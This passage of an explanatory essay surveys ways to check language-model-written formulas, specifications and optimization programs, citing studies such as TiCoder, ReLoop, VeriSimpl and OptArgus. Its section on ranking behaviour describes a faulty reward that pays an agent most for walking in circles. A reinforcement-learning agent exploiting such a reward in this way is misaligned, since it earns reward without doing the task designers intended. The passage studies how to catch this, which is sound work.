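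    Formula:          button → next (alert)
    Translated back:  Whenever a patient presses the button, a nurse gets an
                      alert in the next minute.

The model left out "always" when it wrote the formula, so the formula covers only the first minute of the system's operation. The model then put "always" back when it translated the formula into plain language. The reader sees that the translation matches the request perfectly and signs. People tend to make the same two mistakes. Greenman and colleagues found that people more often dropped operators such as "always" when writing formulas and more often added them when reading.

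A wrong formalization is most likely to go unnoticed when the same model writes the formula and explains it in plain language, because it is likely to misunderstand the formula in the same way both times. If it can still see the request, it may also just repeat the request instead of explaining the formula. A second model that hasn't seen the request can't repeat it, but it may share the first model's misunderstanding.

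Some systems automate the comparison by turning the plain-language version back into a formula and checking whether the two formulas are equivalent. In the example, that would produce the same faulty formula again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) therefore treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient". A disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong either, because a later translation step may have introduced the error.

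Showing a model the request and the formula together may work better than having it translate the formula back into words. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which the same model used both methods. Direct comparison had an F1 score of 0.85 and translating back 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. *claimcheck* also describes a test in which translating back accepted all 60 correct originals but rejected only 40 to 70 percent of the incorrect versions, depending on the type of error.

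### Review by a language model

Language models are poor at finding errors in their own optimization programs unless the program visibly fails. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model three rounds to reflect on its work. The model corrected 66.7 percent of the errors that made a program crash or left the solver without a solution, but only 21.4 percent of the errors in programs that ran and returned an answer.

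Zhou and colleagues then trained a small language model as a reviewer, using 8,254 pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen correct program higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Reviewer | AUC on three collections of problems |
|---|---|
| The small model before training | 0.55 to 0.62 |
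| The model that wrote the programs | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| The small model after training | 0.74 to 0.83 |

An AUC doesn't give a single detection or false-alarm rate, because both depend on the score required for approval. SemOPT accepts a program that scores above 0.6 and otherwise searches for a better one. In one printed example, a correct program scored 0.56 and an incorrect one 0.44. The reviewer ranked them correctly, but the correct program still scored too low for SemOPT to accept it without a search.

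The reviewer seems to compare the program with the request. When Zhou and colleagues changed a diet problem to allow fractions of a food but left the program's whole-number rule in place, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.41. But programs in the training data counted as correct if their optimal value matched the answer key, so the reviewer may have learned to approve some programs with a missing rule.

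OptArgus, the system for which Li and colleagues drew up their list of 83 errors, divides the review among several specialized agents. One checks the objective, another the variables, a third the constraints and a fourth the code. The researchers compared it with a single agent that had the same list and used the same language model:

| | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 484 correct programs | 51.7% | 14.7% |
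| Right kind of error named first, in 1,266 programs with a planted error | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Exact error named first, in the same programs | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 on 6,292 programs written by language models | 0.52 | 0.62 |

OptArgus therefore flagged at least 76.7 percent of the programs with planted errors. It probably did worse on the programs written by language models. Specialists judged 2,084 of these, about a third, to be wrong. Flagging every program would have scored an F1 of 0.50, and the single agent barely improved on that. If OptArgus had the same false-alarm rate on these programs as on the 484 correct ones, its F1 implies that it caught about 58 percent of the wrong programs and that about 20 percent of the programs it passed were wrong.

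A reviewer's verdicts may also be least reliable on a poor draft, where they matter most. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert, with some help from AI-prepared assessments, checked a language model's verdicts on a specification and found 93 of 120 correct for the first version and 109 of 120 for the final one. Five of the 30 automatic edits the expert examined had introduced incorrect claims.

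### What a signature is worth

The value of an approval depends on how often the reader would approve a wrong formalization and on how many formalizations were wrong before review. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote specifications from a requirement and faulty program code, and only about a third to a half of the specifications with correct syntax were right.

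Suppose that 40 out of 100 formalizations are right, and that readers are as accurate as those in the 2024 study, approving 65 percent of the right ones and 35 percent of the wrong ones:

    Right and approved:            40 × 0.65 = 26
    Wrong and approved:            60 × 0.35 = 21
    Share of approvals that are right: 26 ÷ 47 = 55%

The signature raises the chance that a formalization is right from 40 to 55 percent. If 90 out of 100 formalizations had been right before signing, the signature would raise the chance from 90 to 94 percent, and most of that confidence would come from the accuracy of whoever wrote them.

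Approval from a reader who tends to approve is less informative. If such a reader approved 70 percent of right formalizations and 55 percent of wrong ones, their approval would raise the chance that a formalization is right only from 40 to 46 percent. An objection from the same reader would be more informative, raising the chance of an error from 60 to 69 percent. A second approval helps only if the second reader makes different mistakes, since two people who both misread "until" may approve the same faulty rule.

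Careful experts can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author with experience in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, reviewed 300 reference problems. The reviewer compared each part of a formalization with its description, in a fixed order, and recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it. The review found 21 of the 22 confirmed errors, and an attempted proof revealed the other. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. The reviewer found more errors in easy problems than in hard ones, which might mean the review missed some in the hard ones.

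A signature from such a review is good evidence, especially if the file lists what the reader compared and how they tried to break the rule. A signature alone mostly records who is responsible. Some developers approve tests instead of formulas, which lets them judge what the program does in a particular case without reading the logic.

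## Checking with examples, altered inputs and past cases

A test pairs an input with the output a program should return for it. A ward manager who can't read "|a − b| ≤ 1" can still say whether a roster of 3, 3 and 4 weekend shifts is fair. But each test covers a single case, and a right and a wrong formalization give the same result in most cases, so the difficulty is finding the cases where they differ.

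### Examples that separate the candidates

If a language model writes several programs for one request, the inputs on which they disagree show where the request is ambiguous. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, used this idea in a system called TiCoder:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the request.
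2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers that a correct program should pass the test, that it should fail, or that the request doesn't cover this input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer, and returns to step 3 or shows the user what is left.

TiCoder measures how evenly a test splits the programs by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger one. Suppose a language model has written five programs for "remove duplicates". A and B keep the first copy of each number, C keeps one copy and sorts the list, and D and E delete every number that occurs more than once.

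| Test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C, D, E | None | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C | D, E | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2 | C | A, B, D, E | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

The user sees the second test first. Answering "no" leaves D and E. Answering "yes" leaves A, B and C. The answer to the third test then settles whether the list should keep its order, which the user may not have thought about.

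Fifteen people tried TiCoder on three small programming tasks, each of which required finding the one correct program among five. They succeeded 40 percent of the time without TiCoder and 84 percent when they first judged two tests. When they had to supply the correct output themselves, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which isn't reliably different from 40 percent in a group this small. Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, later described the participants as professional developers, but most were PhD students.

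Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from. The tests removed one or two faulty programs before participants saw the rest, which raised the chance of a random pick being right from 20 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. That increase is far too small to explain the whole improvement.

One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. Every participant correctly approved 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, but half of them wrote 3 when asked to supply the answer themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Because TiCoder discards every correct program after a wrong answer, they recommend letting users skip a question.

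A larger trial used a reference solution instead of people to answer the questions. On one collection of Python problems, GPT-4's first-ranked program was right 67 percent of the time before any questions, 82 percent after one question and 84 percent after five. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the detailed results for the seven language models average only about 34, even when the simulated user also corrects wrong outputs. Real users would gain less because they sometimes make mistakes.

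TiCoder can't find a misreading that all the candidates share. If all five programs keep one copy of each number, the test with the repeated 2 scores 0 and the user probably never sees it. Asking for more candidates helps only up to a point, because in about 13 percent of the problems in that collection, none of GPT-4's 100 programs was correct.

### Right answers and spoiled ones

A specification describes the properties a program's output must have without saying how to compute it. It should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and a tester can check both before anyone writes the program. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) first checks that a specification accepts the correct outputs for a few inputs. The paper's tool then corrupts each output in up to five ways, such as by dropping a list element or adding a random one,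 and counts how many corrupted outputs the specification rejects.

He tried this on specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that can prove that a program meets its specification. GPT-4 had written one for the task of finding the elements that two lists have in common:

    Every element of the result is in both lists.
    No element occurs twice in the result.

Human reviewers had rated this specification "strong", the best of their three grades. For the lists (3, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 7, 4, 10), the right answer is (4, 5).

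| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 4 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

A program that always returned an empty list would pass verification, because an empty list has no elements that could break either rule. The specification rejected only 60 percent of the spoiled outputs. In the corrected version, an element is in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists. The correction changes only one symbol in the Dafny code, from `==>` to `<==>`, which helps explain how the reviewers missed the error.

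The tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' ratings. It exposed at least two weak specifications that the reviewers had rated strong. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference. For the numbers 2, 5 and 9, it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 7.

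The first half of the check, which uses unaltered answers, was also useful. In one task the user wanted to delete every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy, and the correct examples exposed the mistake. In a few other cases the specification was right and the example was wrong. For example, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

Whether altered outputs reveal a weak specification depends on how the tool alters them. Suppose a program should pick out the odd numbers in a list and keep their order. For the list 1, 2, 3, the correct output is 1, 3. A tool that only adds or drops elements will try outputs such as 1 or 1, 3, 8, but never 3, 1, so it can't detect that a specification ignores order. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a method of this kind accepted a specification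 for this task that left out the order. *MutDafny* (2025) alters the program instead of its output. If a deliberately damaged program still passes verification, the specification is probably too weak.

Neither approach reveals that a tester has misunderstood the request. If the tester thinks "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy, the examples will follow that reading, and a specification that matches them exactly will still reject every spoiled output.

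### Cutting a limit to a thousandth

Lian and colleagues' system ReLoop checks optimization models without needing known correct answers. If a model limits a resource, taking away nearly all of that resource should change the optimum a lot. If the optimum hardly changes, the limit is probably missing from the model.

A language model first reads the description and lists up to ten constraints that the program should contain, with the number that governs each. ReLoop then multiplies one number at a time, a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the problem again:

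    change = |new optimum − old optimum| ÷ |old optimum|

    below 5%                      → probably missing, try to repair
    5% to 30%                     → uncertain, leave alone
    above 30%, or no plan exists  → present

It tests the costs and revenues in the objective in much the same way. Take the school trip again, with 130 pupils, three drivers, 50-seat coaches for £400 and 15-seat minibuses for £150. Here are four versions of the rule about drivers, with *x* coaches and *y* minibuses:

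| Rule in the program | Cost with 3 drivers | Cost with 0.003 drivers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ drivers (correct) | £1,200 | No plan exists | Present |
| No rule | £1,100 | £1,100 | Probably missing |
| x ≤ drivers (ignores minibuses) | £1,100 | £1,350 | Uncertain (23%) |
| x + ½y ≤ drivers (half a driver per minibus) | £1,100 | No plan exists | Present |

Setting a limit near zero tests whether a rule exists, but not whether its numbers are right. It catches the missing rule. The last program still passes, even though it has a wrong coefficient and sends out four vehicles with three drivers.

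The test can also raise false alarms. If the trip included a £20 parking fee, cutting the fee to 2p would change the total by less than 2 percent, and ReLoop would report the fee as probably missing even though the program includes it.

A further safeguard can undo a correct repair. As Lian and colleagues describe it, ReLoop restores the old program if a repair shifts the optimum by more than 4 percent. The safeguard exists because language models sometimes damage working code. But adding the missing rule about drivers would raise the cost of the trip by 9 percent, from £1,100 to £1,200, so ReLoop would restore the faulty program. Sending the warning to a person before undoing the repair would avoid this.

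On RetailOpt-190, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to reason in four steps raised its accuracy from 22.6 to 31.1 percent, and adding the parameter test brought no further gain. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a collection of 203 simpler problems, the test raised accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 percent. It corrected 11 answers there but made 2 correct answers wrong, so Lian and colleagues' claim that the test never makes results worse is true of total accuracy but not of every problem.

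They attribute the difference to the kinds of error. In simpler problems, programs are often missing just one constraint or cost, which the test can find. On the retail problems, the language models tended to get the whole structure wrong, and the output of such programs can still change plausibly when a limit changes.

ReLoop uses the same language model to write the program and to list the constraints to test, so it never tests for a condition that the model misses both times. It also can't test for conditions that the description leaves out, such as a limit on how many of Louisville's buses could arrive late.

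### Small questions about a large model

Language models have difficulty judging a whole optimization model but can judge one concrete plan much more easily. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference. The solver picks values just within, exactly on and just beyond one of the program's limits. A language model then receives these values and the original description, but not the program, and judges whether each plan would be acceptable.

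In one of their examples, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but a faulty program divides this by 10,000 and allows only 20. The solver therefore generates stocks of 19, 20 and 21. The program rejects 21, but the language model accepts all three based on the description, so the system detects a discrepancy.

This would also expose the wrong coefficient in the school trip example. At the limit of the faulty rule, the solver would propose two coaches and two minibuses, which the rule allows because 2 + ½ × 2 = 3. A language model given the statement "the school has three drivers" should flag that four vehicles are too many.

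VeriSimpl checks the objective by taking the best plan, hiding a value such as the total profit, and asking the language model to calculate it from the rest of the plan. In the timber problem, this showed that the program had counted the same storage cost several times.

The system writes up to ten programs and selects the one with the fewest discrepancies. Average accuracy on four collections rose from 56.6 to 65.5 percent with GPT-4o and from 62.5 to 72.8 percent with the reasoning model R1. Programs that pass every question are more likely to be correct than the rest. With GPT-4o, 91.5 percent of them were correct, but they made up only about a third of the correct programs. With R1, the figures were 78.5 and 23 percent.

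Those averages give each collection equal weight, although one has 269 problems and another has 17. GPT-4o had only about seven fully verified programs on the smallest collection, all of them correct. The 91.5 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate, and the 92.7 percent for the largest collection is more reliable.

Abdul Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss two kinds of error. The questions come from the constraints in the program, so none is designed to reveal a missing constraint, though the language model might notice one by chance. The language model can also misread the description in the same way when it writes the program and when it answers the questions, as it did with "start time" in a problem about shifts. ReLoop looks for missing constraints, so it complements VeriSimpl, which tests the constraints already in the program.

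### Comparing a model with a reference

Sometimes people have a model they trust and want to know whether a new one is equivalent. A company may want a faster version of its delivery planner, or a researcher may want to grade a language model's work. Comparing the optimal values isn't enough, as the school trip with a fourth driver showed. *SOVER* (2026) adds that the values can differ even when the models are equivalent. If one program calculates in pounds and another in pence, the best trip costs 1,200 in the first and 120,000 in the second.

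Zhai, Lawless and colleagues (2025), in *EquivaMap*, compare the plans. Suppose one model counts coaches and another counts coach seats in steps of 50. A language model looks for a way to translate one into the other:

    coach seats = 50 × coaches

EquivaMap then translates the best plan from one model into the terms of the other, for example from three coaches to 150 seats, and checks whether the translated plan is also allowed and optimal there. In tests on pairs of models known to be equivalent, EquivaMap did considerably better than earlier methods.

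This is a stricter test than comparing optimal values, but *FLARE* (2026) objects that it covers only one set of data. A program without the rule about drivers would pass on the trip with four drivers. *FLARE* therefore uses theorem proving to compare the formulations themselves. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) answers several separate questions about how two models are related instead of giving a single verdict, and it leaves a question open if it can't prove the answer.

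Proving that a new model is equivalent to the reference shows only that it is as good as the reference. For example, two roster models that both let the number of weekend shifts per person differ by at most one are equivalent, but both are wrong if the manager wanted a proportional split.

#### Two formalizations of the same text

If there is no trusted reference, two people or language models could formalize the request separately and compare the results. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this approach on 96 clinical trial descriptions that state who may take part. One language model wrote the numerical conditions as a Dafny specification. Another separately wrote a program from the same text, and the verifier checked the program against the specification.

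In a first version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. The programs passed in 50 of 52 cases, but this proved almost nothing because the text had already been interpreted. When each model had to read the text itself, agreement fell to 59.3 percent, even with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles. In about a quarter of the cases the two readings contradicted each other, and in the others one included a condition the other missed.

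Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. Maji told the first model to keep to the literal wording and the second to infer what the doctors probably meant. If the requirement is "adults", the second might write "age ≥ 18" while the first leaves the condition out because the text contains no number. Two models with identical instructions might agree more often, but they could also share more mistakes.

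Two newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed in only 34.4 percent of cases, so more capable models don't necessarily interpret a text the same way. In another pairing, one of the 13 apparent agreements was meaningless because the second model's program called the first model's rule.

A disagreement between the two readings is useful because it points to a sentence that someone should take back to the doctors. Agreement is weaker evidence, and it is worth little unless the readings were independent.

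### Comparing rankings of behaviour

People who can't read a reward function can still say which of two robots behaved better. Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a check that needs no training. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks them by the total reward they earn, and a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is:

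    (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

The result lies between −1 and 1. One of the faulty reward functions in the key-and-door game gave an agent 0.02 for every step forward and 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount of 0.99 per step. Here is how it would rank four runs, if every step in them is a step forward:

| Run | Person's rank | Total reward | Reward's rank |
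|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 10 steps | 1 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Reaches the goal in 40 steps | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Walks 20 steps and stops before the goal | 3 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Walks in circles forever | 4 | 2.00 | 1 |

The reward function ranks only two of the six pairs in the same order as the person does, so the coefficient is (2 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.33. The designer can see that something is wrong before starting hours of training. The table also shows that the reward function scores a slow route higher than a fast one.

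The coefficient depends on which runs the person sees. It would be 0.33 without the agent that walks in circles, and a perfect 1 with only the first and third runs. Somebody therefore has to think of the bad behaviour, or find it by training an agent and watching it.

Rankings of single runs also reveal little about weights. A person would rank a hospital robot that makes one delivery safely above one that makes two and injures somebody, but any injury penalty worth more than one delivery gives the same ranking. To test whether the penalty is large enough, the person has to compare risks, such as one extra delivery against a one in two million chance of an injury. The coefficient allows this because it can compare distributions of runs, not just single runs. It also accepts partial rankings, so people needn't invent preferences.

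*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports a user study in which practitioners saw the coefficient while they adjusted a reward function. Their agents succeeded more often, and they rated the work as 30 percent less demanding. But a low coefficient only shows that a reward is wrong, not how to fix it, and practitioners still went through about 40 versions of their designs.

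### Running new code on old cases

An agency that replaces a program, or automates decisions that people used to make, already has thousands of past cases in its files. It can run the new code on them, list every case where the result differs from the old decision, and have someone who knows the rule work out which is wrong.

The French tax authority's computer system would suit this check well. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes how researchers are helping the authority modernize it. The tax code has about 3,500 pages, and the program that calculates what each taxpayer owes is written in M, a language made for the purpose in 1990. The program is hard to maintain and may contain mistakes. The researchers worked out exactly what instructions in M mean, designed a cleaner language called M++ and wrote a compiler, Mlang, which translates both languages into working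 programs.

Since the compiler also handles the old language, the authority could process the same tax return with the old and new code and compare the amounts. Suppose the old code calculates a family's tax as €2,140 and the new code calculates it as €2,290. A tax official might trace the difference to a child who turned 18 during the year and find that the new code had applied the wrong date, without needing to read the rest of the program.

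It is worth running every case instead of a sample, because many errors affect few people. If a mistake changes one result in 200, the chance that a random sample of 100 cases contains none of them is:

    0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

If an error affects one case in 200, a random sample needs about 600 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected case. A computer can process every past case, and people only have to look at those where the outcome changes. If Gothenburg's school authority had run its program on the previous year's applicants, it could have seen the program move pupils to schools across the river.

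The check would also have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's formula. For someone like Lee, the formula would have produced an income of $1,000 a fortnight where the department's file showed zero.

Past decisions can also reveal conditions that nobody thought to state. For example, a modeller could compare a new bus plan with routes that planners had drawn by hand and ask why the old routes avoided certain stops.

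However, old decisions can be wrong. If one of the American states that judged whole households had replaced its Medicaid system and compared the results, a new program with the same fault would have matched every old decision, while a correct one would have produced thousands of differences. Someone therefore has to settle each kind of difference by reading the law. Independent records can help, as in Bae's comparison of legal programs with companies' own disclosures.

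#### When the rule changes

An agency should rerun past cases whenever the law changes, and expect some results to differ. After Australia's parliament changed "must" to "may" in 2022, the system that cancelled benefits would have given the same results on past cases, since nobody had changed the code. A tester looking for unexpected differences would have found none and approved the system.

A better check starts with past cases that the new rule should treat differently, such as a job seeker who missed a morning appointment but arrived that afternoon. Under the new law, the correct output for such a case was "send to an officer", not "cancel" or "spare". Testing one such case would have shown that the system never produced that output.

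Before the amendment took effect, the department could have asked people to review a few dozen old files under the new wording, as it did with every cancellation years later. The results would have given it good reason to doubt its belief that nothing would change.

As with the automatic cancellations, lost discretion is easier to see in totals than in single cases. If officers used to spare 30 percent of people and the new program spares none, the program has probably removed a judgement that the law requires. But if the discretion is new, there are no old totals to compare with.

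### Which errors each check can find

The table below rates how well each check finds five kinds of error. "Likely" means the check would usually expose the error if done properly, and "possible" means the result depends on having a suitable example or candidate program. The ratings for equivalence checks assume a correct reference, and those for past cases assume that most of the old decisions were sound. All the ratings are judgements based on how the checks work, since nobody has tested all seven on the same set of errors.

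| Check | Wrong stand-in | Wrong unit or period | Missing condition | Wrong weight | Lost discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing examples (TiCoder) | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Right and spoiled outputs | Possible | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Altered parameters (ReLoop) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if the description states it | Unlikely | Unlikely |
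| Simplified questions (VeriSimpl) | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Equivalence with a reference | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Ranking of behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, if people compare risks | Unlikely |
| Past cases | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible, in the totals |
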